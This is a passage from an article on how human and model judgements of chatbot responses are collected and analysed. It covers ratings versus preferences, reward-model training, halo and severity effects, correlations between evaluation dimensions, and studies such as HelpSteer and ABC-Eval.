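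Bansal and colleagues explain the conflicts by saying that people attend to different qualities in each format. Raters in one example preferred a dense response to a dull one, but the raters who scored it alone penalised its density. Ordinary disagreement between people may explain much of the rest. When the researchers compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the conflict between formats in the same way gives about 63%. Changing the format and the people together thus produced about as much disagreement as changing the people alone. (Results pooled from three raters should agree better than one person's answers, so the format may still have had some effect.)

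Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They had both responses in a pair scored side by side from 1 to 7. These scores conflicted with the scores for single responses in 58% of pairs, even though the scale was the same. Either seeing a second response changes the scores, or the scores were too noisy to match any other set of ratings.

### The same raters in both formats

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three professional translators judged each translation in three ways, so that differences between the methods would not come from using different people. They marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, and said which of the two was better and whether it was much better, with ties allowed. The researchers converted the results into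 "better", "worse" or "equal" and calculated Krippendorff's alpha.

| Languages | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Comparison only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Comparing translations without marking errors barely improved agreement. Marking errors side by side helped more, especially for German. When two translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both much more often if they saw the translations side by side (68% of the time instead of 27% for Chinese, and 79% instead of 45% for German). Song and colleagues suggest that people who only compare have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads, and that different people weigh them differently.

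All three methods produced stable system rankings, and comparison alone cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Song and colleagues deliberately chose systems of similar quality, which partly explains the low alphas. The results come from translation, where the source text limits what a good answer can be, so the benefit of comparing might differ in open conversation.

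Even the same person may score the same response differently on different occasions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which annotators gave identical content different scores. It classed 57% of these cases as ones where people had no real opinion of the response, and 32% as ones where people could reasonably judge it in more than one way. One annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. Making annotators choose between two responses wouldn't give them a stable opinion if they had none, and the inconsistency would be harder to see unless someone repeated the comparison.

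### What each format gives a reward model

Companies also use human judgements to train reward models, which predict how people would judge a response and then guide the training of a chatbot. A reward model trained on ratings learns to predict the score. One trained on choices usually follows the Bradley-Terry formula and learns to give the preferred response a higher number than the rejected one. Wang and colleagues also used the strength of each preference, by minimising:

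loss = −m × log(predicted probability that the preferred response wins)

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" rating counts as much as three "slightly better" ratings. The table shows how often each reward model picked the right response on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
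| Choices without strength | 91.5% |
| Choices with strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then choices with strength | 93.7% |

Ratings and graded preferences were about equally useful, since the 0.3-point gap between them could easily be chance on a test of this size. Combining them worked best, which suggests that each format adds something, but the margin is small. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues stopped using RewardBench because the best models scored above 95% and parts of the test favoured certain models.

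A model trained on ratings predicts helpfulness on the annotators' own scale, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model, which is trained on preferences, have no fixed meaning, so a developer can use them only to compare responses to the same prompt. One such model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on the test.

Raters' habits can also carry over to reward models trained on their judgments. A reward model trained on the English part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* picked a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but over a long wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For a model trained on the multilingual part, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

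The format of the final evaluation can also affect which reward model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. When people made choices, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings, the model trained on choices raised it by 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.0. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a reward model does better when the evaluation uses the same format as its training data. The results from choices support this, but with 553 prompts, the 0.7-point gap in the results from ratings is too small to count as evidence.

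### Scoring both replies side by side

A form can collect both scores and preferences, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* did. Raters see two responses together, score each one, and then say which they prefer and by how much. The scores show whether either response is good enough, and the preference separates responses with equal scores. *MENLO* (2025) found that language models scored responses in 47 languages much more reliably when they saw two at once, even though the goal was a separate score for each.

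However, a reply's score may then depend on the reply shown beside it, as may have happened with Shum and colleagues' baseline chatbot. Researchers who need to compare scores across studies should therefore also show some replies alone, or use the same reference chatbot in every pair.

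## Why scores on different dimensions rise and fall together

Replies that score well on one dimension often score well on others. In Shum and colleagues' study, for example, scores for consistency and engagingness correlated at 0.67. Two dimensions may correlate strongly because they measure the same quality, in which case a researcher could drop one of the questions, but a strong correlation can also have other causes. Two questions about the same quality can also correlate weakly.

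### Five other sources of a strong correlation

One quality may affect another. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations contain a contradiction, and the user loses interest in 15 of those 20 but in only 20 of the other 80. Contradiction and loss of interest then correlate at 0.42. They are still different things, because 20 users lost interest without meeting a contradiction, and fixing only the contradictions would not help them.

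Definitions can also overlap, as they did when Shum and colleagues counted a reply's fit with the conversation towards engagingness. In the extreme case, raters would treat fit as the same thing as consistency, and would base engagingness half on fit and half on an unrelated wish to go on talking. If both halves varied equally, this overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.71 between consistency and engagingness, slightly more than the study found.

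The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a reply, or impression of one quality, influences the scores for other qualities. In the museum example, the reply recommending Monday deserves about 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency, and the clumsy reply recommending Tuesday deserves about 2 for fluency and 5 for consistency. A rater who likes the polish of the Monday reply might give the same fluency scores but give the Monday reply 4 for consistency and the Tuesday reply 3. The reply with the contradiction would then have the higher consistency score.

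Differences in rater severity can produce a perfect correlation between two dimensions even when the scores contain no information about the replies. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 5 for both fluency and consistency, and another gives every reply a 3 for both. In the pooled scores, fluency and consistency always match, so their correlation is exactly 1. But neither rater has distinguished any reply from any other, so subtracting each rater's average from their scores would leave only zeros.

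A mix of very good and very bad systems has a similar effect, as these four replies show.

| Reply | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot, first reply | 5 | 4 |
| Good chatbot, second reply | 4 | 5 |
| Bad chatbot, first reply | 2 | 1 |
| Bad chatbot, second reply | 1 | 2 |

For each chatbot, the more fluent of its two replies is the less consistent one, so the correlation between fluency and consistency is −1. Across all four replies, the correlation is 0.8 because one chatbot scores higher on both.

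*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) pooled ratings of replies by people and language models, which may have contributed to its correlations. Across 874 ratings, overall quality correlated at 0.66 with interestingness, 0.57 with keeping to the context and 0.50 with naturalness. The gap between human and model replies changed during the conversation on all six dimensions. Pooling different chatbots can't explain the 0.67 correlation in Shum and colleagues' study, which used a single chatbot's replies, but a single chatbot can also produce a mix of good and garbled replies.

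### Why a weak correlation doesn't prove distinctness

Random errors weaken correlations. If two dimensions correlate at 0.9 but the scores for each have a reliability of only 0.3, the scores will correlate at about 0.27. The correlation is this low because the raters' scores are mostly noise, but a researcher might conclude that the dimensions are nearly unrelated.

A correlation can also be weak because one quality hardly varies. If consistency and engagingness correlate at 0.67 in a varied set of replies, choosing replies so that consistency varies half as much would lower that to about 0.41, assuming a straight-line relation. This especially affects fluency, because nearly all replies from current chatbots are fluent. So a low correlation between fluency and engagingness today doesn't show that raters have become better at telling them apart.

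*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely example of this. Three researchers rated feedback that language models had written on computer science assignments. Five of the six content dimensions had correlations of 0.36 to 0.68 with the total for the other dimensions, but clarity had a correlation of only 0.10. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, because the models nearly always wrote clearly. They kept the dimension, which makes sense because students would need to know if a future model wrote unclear feedback.

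### Correcting for unreliable scores

If researchers know how reliable the scores are, they can estimate how strongly the qualities themselves correlate:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

The table applies this to a correlation of 0.67.

| Reliability of both scores | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 |
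| 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 |

A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation in one quality unexplained by the other, so measuring both could be worthwhile, whereas a correlation of 0.96 leaves only about 8%. Shum and colleagues don't report reliability, so their correlation of 0.67 is compatible with either figure and doesn't show whether consistency and engagingness are distinct.

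The last row gives an impossible value, since no correlation can exceed 1. This can happen by chance in a small study, or because the data break the formula's main assumption that errors in the two scores are unrelated.

Halo and severity both break this assumption, because they push a rater's scores on both dimensions the same way. Suppose consistency and engagingness are unrelated. In each score, 50% of the variance comes from the quality itself, 30% from how much the rater likes the reply, and 20% from separate errors. Different raters share only the 50% that comes from quality, so a researcher who estimates reliability from their agreement gets 0.5. But one rater's liking affects both of that rater's scores, which therefore correlate at 0.3. The formula then gives 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, although the true correlation is 0.

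Having the same raters repeat their work wouldn't solve the problem. If they liked the same replies the second time, reliability would be 0.8 and the corrected correlation about 0.38. The formula is meant to remove the effect of errors, but here it would make a false correlation larger.

### Looking closer at 0.40, 0.46 and 0.67

In Shum and colleagues' ratings, fluency correlated at 0.40 with consistency and at 0.46 with engagingness. Perhaps consistency and engagingness correlated at 0.67 only because both depend on fluency. A partial correlation tests this by estimating how closely two scores are related among replies with the same score on a third dimension:

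(0.67 − 0.40 × 0.46) ÷ √((1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.46²)) ≈ 0.60

Holding fluency constant therefore removes little of the correlation. But the remaining 0.60 could come from the overlapping definitions, or from a halo that affects consistency and engagingness more than fluency. The calculation also relies on the fluency score, which is an imperfect measure of fluency. If that score had a reliability of 0.7 and its errors were unrelated to the other scores, the partial correlation would fall to about 0.55 after correcting for those errors.

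Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of all three dimensions' scores that captures the most variation. With the scores put on the same scale, this sum, the first principal component, accounts for about 68% of the variance. It would account for 33% if the dimensions were unrelated and 100% if they were perfectly correlated.

The 68% could reflect a single underlying quality, but three unrelated qualities would give the same figure if differences in rater severity made up slightly more than half of the variance in each score. Even if there is one main quality, some of the other 32% could come from real differences between replies rather than noise. These could include the replies that matter most to a developer, such as fluent ones that contradict the chatbot's persona.

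Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the scores share from what is specific to each by treating each score as a weighted sum of one or more hidden factors plus a remainder. In this case, a single factor reproduces all three correlations exactly if it correlates at 0.52 with fluency, 0.76 with consistency and 0.88 with engagingness. For example, the correlation between consistency and engagingness is 0.76 × 0.88, or 0.67. But one factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so this perfect fit is not evidence for a single factor. Researchers need at least four dimensions to test whether one factor is enough, and more to test for several.

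Factor analysis also can't show what a factor represents. A factor that affects every score could be the general quality of the replies, the raters' general impression of them, or differences in how severely raters score. The next section describes the results of Petrova and colleagues' factor analysis of judgements of recent models.

### Across responses or across systems

The correlation between two dimensions can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated across individual responses or across systems, using each system's average scores. The first shows whether responses that score well on one dimension also score well on the other, and the second shows whether systems do.

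In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) had 776 people each talk for ten minutes to a voice assistant running one of seven models, chosen at random. Each person then scored the conversation from 1 to 6 on overall satisfaction and four other dimensions. The table shows some of the correlations.

| Dimensions | Across 776 conversations | Across 7 models |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and task effectiveness | 0.53 | 0.95 |
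| Naturalness and speech understanding | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Response quality and task effectiveness | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Each model's average covers about 111 conversations, so most differences between individual conversations and participants cancel out. The remaining differences arise mainly because some models were better at nearly everything. A company with more money and better engineers may improve both naturalness and effectiveness, so the two scores can rise together even though they measure different qualities.

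The correlations across models are also imprecise. With only seven models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.95 runs from about 0.67 to 0.99. The correlations with satisfaction ranged from 0.949 for speech understanding to 0.978, a difference too small to need an explanation. Gan and colleagues suggest that a ceiling effect explains why speech understanding had the lowest correlation, but the models' average scores for understanding covered a slightly wider range than those for naturalness, which correlated at 0.970 with satisfaction.

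The correlations across conversations have a different weakness. Each participant scored only one conversation, so a generous participant raised all the scores for that conversation, and the researchers can't separate the participant's generosity from the conversation's quality.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing among these seven models would learn little about their ranking from a separate naturalness score. A developer looking for conversations that succeeded but felt unnatural would need that score, because there should be many such conversations at a correlation of 0.53.

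### Collecting the dimensions separately

If raters' scores on several dimensions affect one another, asking about one dimension at a time might help. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested this with sentences that three systems had generated from structured data. Three crowdworkers judged each sentence, and there were 100 sentences per system.

The workers judged naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced the sentence), informativeness (whether it gave all the useful information in the data) and overall quality. In one setup, they judged all three in a single task. In the other, each had its own task, and workers judging naturalness didn't see the data.

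Each setup used three scoring methods: a six-point scale; magnitude estimation, in which workers score a sentence relative to a reference sentence whose score is fixed; and RankME, in which workers do this for several sentences at once and so rank them. The table gives the correlation from the single task first, then the one from separate tasks.

| Questions | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
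|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 / −0.01 | 0.44 / −0.03 | 0.28 / −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.74 |
| Naturalness and informativeness | 0.15 / −0.18 | 0.03 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.08 |

Using separate tasks removed the correlation between naturalness and quality, but the correlation between informativeness and quality rose with every method. Novikova and colleagues assume that informativeness and quality stayed correlated because workers saw the data in both tasks. If so, correlations between ratings depend on what raters can see as well as how many questions they answer. The separate tasks also hid the data from workers judging naturalness, so the study can't show whether separating the questions or hiding the data removed the correlation between naturalness and quality.

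A correlation of zero isn't clearly right either. Workers were told to consider fluency when rating quality, so natural sentences should have scored at least a little higher for quality. When workers rated quality on its own with the data in front of them, they may have mainly checked whether the facts were right.

The results from the single task are good evidence that a worker's errors on one question were related to their errors on the other. On the six-point scale, agreement between workers (the intraclass correlation) was only 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. If each worker's errors on the two questions were unrelated, the scores could correlate at no more than √(0.07 × 0.02), or about 0.04, and averages over three workers at no more than about 0.10. The actual correlation was 0.54, so most of it probably came from halo or severity rather than from differences between the sentences.

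A competition between 20 text-generation systems later adopted the separate tasks. According to *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), this setup helps minimise the correlation between naturalness and quality. But a low correlation isn't a good goal in itself, because if systems that write naturally also write better overall, accurate scores for the two should be correlated.

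A stronger design assigns each dimension to a different group of raters. If one group scores only consistency and another only engagingness, one person's liking for a reply can't affect both scores. In the earlier example with unrelated qualities, the correlation would fall from 0.3 to 0. The correction for unreliability also becomes safer, because the two groups' errors are more likely to be unrelated.

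Different raters can still share a bias. If confident, polished language makes most people overlook contradictions, scores for fluency and consistency will correlate even when different groups give them. Using separate groups doesn't fix overlapping definitions either.

### Comparing dimensions across methods

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a broader test, the multitrait-multimethod comparison. Researchers measure each dimension in at least two ways, preferably very different ones. Two measurements of the same dimension should correlate more strongly than measurements of different dimensions.

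Suppose one group of raters scores replies from 1 to 5 for consistency and engagingness. A second group gives yes/no labels for whether each reply contradicts anything and whether they would go on talking. The correlations might look like this, with all measures arranged so that higher is better:

| What the researcher compares | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Consistency scores and consistency labels | 0.60 |
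| Engagingness scores and engagingness labels | 0.55 |
| One dimension's scores and the other's labels | 0.30 |
| Consistency scores and engagingness scores | 0.67 |

The two methods agree fairly well on each dimension and much less across dimensions, which suggests that the dimensions are at least partly distinct. But the highest correlation is between different dimensions that the same people scored on the same form, so the dimensions fail the strictest part of the test. The gap between 0.67 and 0.30 suggests that the raters or the form account for much of the correlation between dimensions.

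*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) used this test on six personality traits of language models that simulate users. In 99% of the 360 comparisons on its main dataset, two measurements of the same trait correlated significantly. But in only 79% was this correlation higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, and in 71% it was higher than those between different traits measured by the same method. All three conditions held in 68%. On two other datasets, creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were the hardest traits to tell apart from the others, while respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every time.

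Researchers can also treat a language model as one of the methods. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) compared how experts and two versions of GPT scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. But such comparisons are less informative the more biases the models share with people.

### Does a dimension add information?

Incremental prediction tests whether adding a dimension's scores to those on other dimensions improves the prediction of an outcome. As a simple example, the table shows how much of the variation in overall satisfaction a straight-line prediction would explain, based on Gan and colleagues' correlations across conversations.

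| Scores the prediction uses | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Task effectiveness | 61.0% |
| Task effectiveness and response quality | 67.4% |
| Task effectiveness and naturalness | 67.3% |

Response quality correlates more strongly with satisfaction than naturalness does (0.77 compared with 0.63). But adding either one to task effectiveness improves the prediction of satisfaction by almost the same amount, because response quality overlaps more with task effectiveness. A researcher who kept only the dimensions with the highest correlations would drop naturalness and lose useful information.

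A dimension's correlation with satisfaction doesn't measure its importance, because a fault that bothers nearly everyone to a similar degree explains little of why some people are more satisfied than others. Gan and colleagues conclude from the correlations that people care more about function than naturalness, yet a robotic or unnatural way of speaking was the most common complaint, appearing in 42.8% of the 621 comments that expressed dissatisfaction.

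The outcome in this example is another score from the same person on the same form, so halo and severity probably inflate all the correlations. A better outcome would be measured separately from the ratings, such as whether the user returned the next day. The next section covers how *Don't Forget Your ABC's* used incremental prediction to compare rating methods for chatbots.

Dimensions that reflect the same few factors can still each affect a decision. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) analysed 210 attempts at consulting tasks, each scored on five criteria. The scores were so closely related that the criteria probably reflected only two or three factors, but each criterion still added information about whether an attempt was acceptable. If a report must pass every criterion, a criterion whose scores usually rise and fall with the others can still decide the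 outcome when it is the only one the report fails.

### Estimating halo in people and models

Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, from August 2026, shows how much an estimate of halo depends on the method. It used the many-facet Rasch model (see the section on strict and lenient raters) to predict each score, then correlated the residuals, the parts of the scores the model hadn't predicted, across dimensions. If a rater gives an essay higher scores than predicted on every dimension, this may be halo. Ordinary correlations between the scores wouldn't be evidence of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things.

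The audit estimated halo for the same trained human raters twice, first using only human scores and then adding scores from 11 language models that had rated the same essays.

| Essays | People only | People and models together |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.26 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The raters' scores were the same, but the calculation compared them against a different standard. When the analysis includes only the two people, their shared opinion of an essay largely determines its estimated quality, so that opinion leaves few residuals. When it also includes 11 models, the models' scores probably dominate the estimate. If both people then rate an essay higher than the models do, their scores are higher than predicted on all dimensions, which looks like halo.

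This change also reversed the audit's main comparison. Sunkavalli had first found somewhat more halo in models than in people, but the two groups had scored different essays. When the comparison used the same essays, no model showed more halo than the human rater who showed the most, out of two. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and warns against comparing halo estimates from studies that use different texts or calculations.

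The audit also had six cheaper models score 125 essays with a separate call for each dimension. The median estimate of halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This test was exploratory. People might benefit less from answering the questions separately because they may remember disliking the essay, while a model in a new call has no access to its earlier scores.

Qian and colleagues compared human and model ratings of tutoring feedback on 16 dimensions. Several dimensions were positively correlated in the human ratings, while most pairs of dimensions had correlations near zero in the model's ratings. The researchers suggest that people judged the feedback as a whole, in line with the halo effect, and that the model applied each criterion more mechanically.

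The evidence for this is weak, because the people and the model rated different texts. The people rated 200 pieces of feedback and the model 2,000. The model also gave nearly all the feedback high scores for content, with averages between 91 and 99 out of 100, which leaves little variation to correlate. Its chance-corrected agreement with people on those dimensions was only 0.32, so unreliable scores may have weakened the correlations further. Comparing both sets of scores for the same 200 texts would be a fairer test.

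Neither study rated chatbot conversations, so neither can show how much halo there is in scores for a dimension such as engagingness.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that experts and two model judges separated four criteria for summaries much more sharply than crowdworkers did. When groups rate the same texts, such a difference must come from the raters. But the study treated a lower Krippendorff's alpha between criteria as sharper separation, and alpha also falls when a group scores one criterion higher than another on average. A group can therefore appear to separate two criteria well even if its scores for them rise and fall together.

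Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, looked for halo in model judges by dividing texts into two groups. In the first group, human scores for the target dimension were close to those for the other dimensions, and in the second they were far apart. A judge that relies on a general impression should do worse on the second group. Most of the judges they tested did worse on that group, on four tasks that included conversation.

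One check used a method that only compares a summary's individual facts with the source, so fluency should hardly affect it. The gap between the two groups was not significant for this method, but it was for general-purpose judges. However, the test uses human scores as the correct answers. When a person's scores on two dimensions are far apart, one of them may be a mistake, and then even a perfect judge would seem to do worse on that text.

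### Changing one quality at a time

The most direct test of whether raters can separate two dimensions is to alter one quality and hold the others fixed. A researcher could take 50 replies and write two new versions of each, one with a contradiction and one with broken grammar. Each rater should see only one version of a reply, so that the comparison doesn't reveal what the researcher changed. Invented results might look like this:

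| Change to the reply | Fluency | Consistency | Engagingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added contradiction | −0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Broken grammar | −1.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |

The contradiction barely affects fluency scores, so raters can notice an inconsistency without marking down the language. But broken grammar lowers consistency scores by 0.6 points, even though those replies contain no contradictions. This suggests a halo effect, in which poor fluency influences how raters score consistency, unless the grammar was so bad that they misread the replies.

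The fall in engagingness after a contradiction is harder to interpret. It could be a halo effect, but the contradiction may actually make people less willing to go on talking. The test for a halo effect is therefore clearest when the change can't affect the other quality, as when a contradiction is introduced and raters score fluency. To find out whether a contradiction puts people off, researchers could let them continue the conversation and count how many do.

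Some qualities are hard to change without changing others. A more engaging version of a reply is often longer, more specific or funnier, and raters may respond to any of these. This risk is lower when several people write the new versions and the versions are checked against the originals for matching length and content.

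## Whether the dimensions prove distinct in practice

Nvidia collected its HelpSteer ratings twice, on the same five dimensions. The ratings were meant for training better assistants rather than testing whether raters can tell dimensions apart, but comparing the two sets shows how correlations between dimensions can change when the responses change, even if raters judge responses the same way as before.

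### Helpfulness, correctness and coherence

For the first set, *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had one of Nvidia's language models write four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 raters, who had taken a training course and a test on 35 sample responses, scored them from 0 to 4. The final dataset has 37,120 responses, with one rater's scores for each.

For the second set, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used stronger and more varied models. Each response was scored by at least three raters, who saw the two responses to a prompt one after the other. The researchers kept the three sets of scores that agreed most. Together with the company that supplied the raters, they excluded about half of all annotations, which left 21,362 responses. The table gives the 2023 figure before the 2024 figure.

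| Dimension | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 / 2.87 | 0.98 / 1.27 | |
| Correctness | 2.84 / 2.96 | 0.99 / 1.27 | 0.85 / 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 / 3.64 | 0.77 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 / 1.70 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.24 / 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 / 2.00 | 0.93 / 0.76 | 0.26 / 0.06 |

Coherence seems to have become more distinct from helpfulness. But most responses in the later set scored near the top for coherence, and scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything. The effect of the spread is easy to see if we write the correlation as:

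correlation = slope × (standard deviation of coherence ÷ standard deviation of helpfulness)

The slope is how much helpfulness rises, on average, with each extra point of coherence. It was 0.81 in the first set and 0.97 in the second, so each point of coherence lost went with a slightly larger drop in helpfulness in the second set, even though the correlation was lower. If the slope had stayed at 0.81, the change in standard deviations alone would have lowered the correlation from 0.63 to 0.41, which is further than it fell.

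The narrower spread of coherence scores would by itself have lowered the correlation to about 0.57, which accounts for roughly half of the actual fall. The wider spread of helpfulness scores can account for the rest. These calculations assume a straight-line relation between the two scores, which is doubtful so close to the top of the scale, but they provide no evidence that raters had become better at separating the two dimensions.

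The slope for verbosity, however, fell from 0.27 to 0.10, so the spread of the scores can't explain the whole change. Wang and colleagues conclude that length influenced the later raters less. But the responses had also become three times as long, and extra detail improves a short answer more than a long one. If the best length is in the middle, answers that are too short or too long score lower, and the correlation can be close to zero even though length matters a great deal.

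### Two names for nearly the same score

In the first set, correctness alone accounts for 0.8525², or 72.7%, of the variance in helpfulness. Wang and colleagues report that the four other dimensions together account for 73.0%, so coherence, complexity and verbosity added only about 0.3 percentage points. Each dimension's contribution was statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution usually is. For coherence to add so little, its scores must have correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8 with those for correctness.

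In the second set, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94. Chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.79 on both dimensions. If the published scores are averages over three raters, their reliability is about 0.92, and correcting the correlation for this unreliability gives 0.94 ÷ 0.92, or slightly more than 1. Either raters treated the two dimensions as one quality, or the same errors affected both scores.

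The wider spread of correctness scores would by itself have raised their correlation with helpfulness from 0.85 to about 0.90, and less noisy scores could explain the rest of the increase. This is a simpler explanation than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that correctness mattered more for helpfulness once nearly all the responses were coherent. The prompts, models, raters and filtering all changed between the two sets, so the comparison can't isolate one cause.

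The guidelines also made overlap between correctness and helpfulness likely. They define a correct response as one that avoids mistakes and covers everything the instruction required, and a response that misses the request is bound to be unhelpful too. In one training example, the user asks for a two-sentence summary of a text about blue light, and the response just repeats the text's first sentence. The sentence is accurate, but because the response doesn't do the task, its reference scores are 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, compared with 4 for coherence. Raters can learn from this example to separate coherence from the other two dimensions, but not correctness from helpfulness.

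Agreement on coherence in the second set was only 0.17 at first. One point that needed clarifying was whether raters should consider earlier turns. After clarification and filtering, agreement reached 0.43.

Under the later guidelines, raters also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as incorrect information, missing information and contradictions. A developer can learn more from these than from a correctness score of 2, which could mean that the response was false or only incomplete.

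### ABC-Eval's sixteen behaviours

ABC-Eval, the method from *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, relies entirely on yes/no labels of this kind. The researchers tested it on 400 conversations that 46 students had held with four chatbots, 100 for each chatbot. The conversations averaged 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. Surge annotators then judged them in four ways:

- For behaviour labels, they marked whether each chatbot reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, repeating information, ignoring the user or stating a false fact. The researchers divided the labels among eight tasks.
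- For turn ratings, they scored each reply from 1 to 5 on Finch and Choi's eight dimensions, with a separate task for each dimension.
- For conversation ratings, they scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on all eight dimensions in a single task.
- For comparisons, they chose the better of two conversations on all eight dimensions in a single task. They could answer "neither" if they saw no difference.

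The division into small tasks was a response to a pilot study in which annotators handled four to nine behaviour labels at a time. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.18, and the annotators said they had too many labels to keep track of. With one to four labels per task, alpha rose to 0.49. Some of this gain came from using more graduate students, but alpha also rose among graduate students alone, from 0.39 to 0.50.

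The researchers also used mistakes from the pilots to write three training conversations for each task. Annotators labelled a conversation without seeing the correct answers, then saw where they had gone wrong and why. They qualified if they made mistakes on fewer than three turns of the last conversation, or fewer than two in the tasks on antisocial and unintelligible replies. In a test with four undergraduates, alpha was 0.43 for everyone and 0.45 for those who passed, so it remained unclear whether this screening helped.

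In the main study, two annotators judged each of 100 conversations. They agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most ratings or comparisons. But the paper describes training conversations only for the behaviour labels. If annotators had no such practice for the other tasks, some of the difference in agreement may come from the training rather than the format.

### Which judgements predict overall quality?

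The researchers then tested how well each label or score predicted a conversation's overall quality, as judged by the student who had held it. Nobody both labeled a conversation and judged its overall quality, so one annotator's halo effect can't explain a link between the two.

Judgements about emotional understanding, relevance and consistency predicted quality best. Among these judgements, the behaviour labels generally predicted quality better than the matching ratings, and the comparisons predicted it worst. Common-sense errors were among the strongest predictors, although none of the eight rated dimensions is specifically about common sense. A chatbot's correct use of facts predicted little, perhaps because casual conversations seldom depended on facts.

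To find out which judgements added distinct information about quality, the researchers used backward stepwise regression, a form of incremental prediction that starts with all the judgements from one method and removes them one at a time. A judgement adds nothing distinct if the others explain just as much of the variation in quality without it. Suppose that scores for consistency, relevance and grammaticality together explain 30% of the variation, but only 29% without grammaticality, 24% without relevance and 20% without consistency. The analysis would remove grammaticality first, because that reduces the explained variation least, and then repeat the calculation with the other two.

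Behaviour labels as a group explained more of the variation in quality than any other method. Seven of them were both important and distinct: self-contradiction, repetition, irrelevance, ignoring the user, errors of common sense, empathy and lack of empathy. Turn ratings were also fairly distinct. The dimensions in conversation ratings and comparisons were the least distinct, so once a few were included, the others added little.

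This suggests that people who judge a whole conversation form one general impression of it. Smith and colleagues' win rates also support this, since they were often similar whichever question raters answered. But one annotator answered all eight questions about a conversation in the same task, whereas the turn ratings had a separate task for each dimension. The dimensions could therefore have been less distinct in the conversation ratings because the form had more questions. Collecting conversation ratings one dimension at a time would show which explanation is right.

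The test is also lenient. The researchers counted a judgement as useful if it raised adjusted R², a measure of fit that penalizes each extra predictor, but a useless predictor still raises adjusted R² about a third of the time. The test covers only distinct information about quality, so a label for whether the chatbot talks about its own life could differ from every other label and still fail if users don't care either way.

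### Telling the chatbots apart

Four chatbots make six pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs differed significantly at the 5% level under each kind of judgement, using 32 conversations per chatbot or 32 comparisons per pair.

| Quality | Behaviour labels | Turn ratings | Conversation ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-contradiction 5, repetition 3, contradicting the user 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
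| Emotional understanding | Lack of empathy 5, empathy 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Informativeness | False facts 6, correct facts 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance | Irrelevance 2, ignoring the user 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Self-contradiction labels separated five pairs. Graded consistency scores separated two, whether annotators rated single replies or whole conversations, and comparisons of consistency separated only one. For relevance, however, ratings did at least as well as labels.

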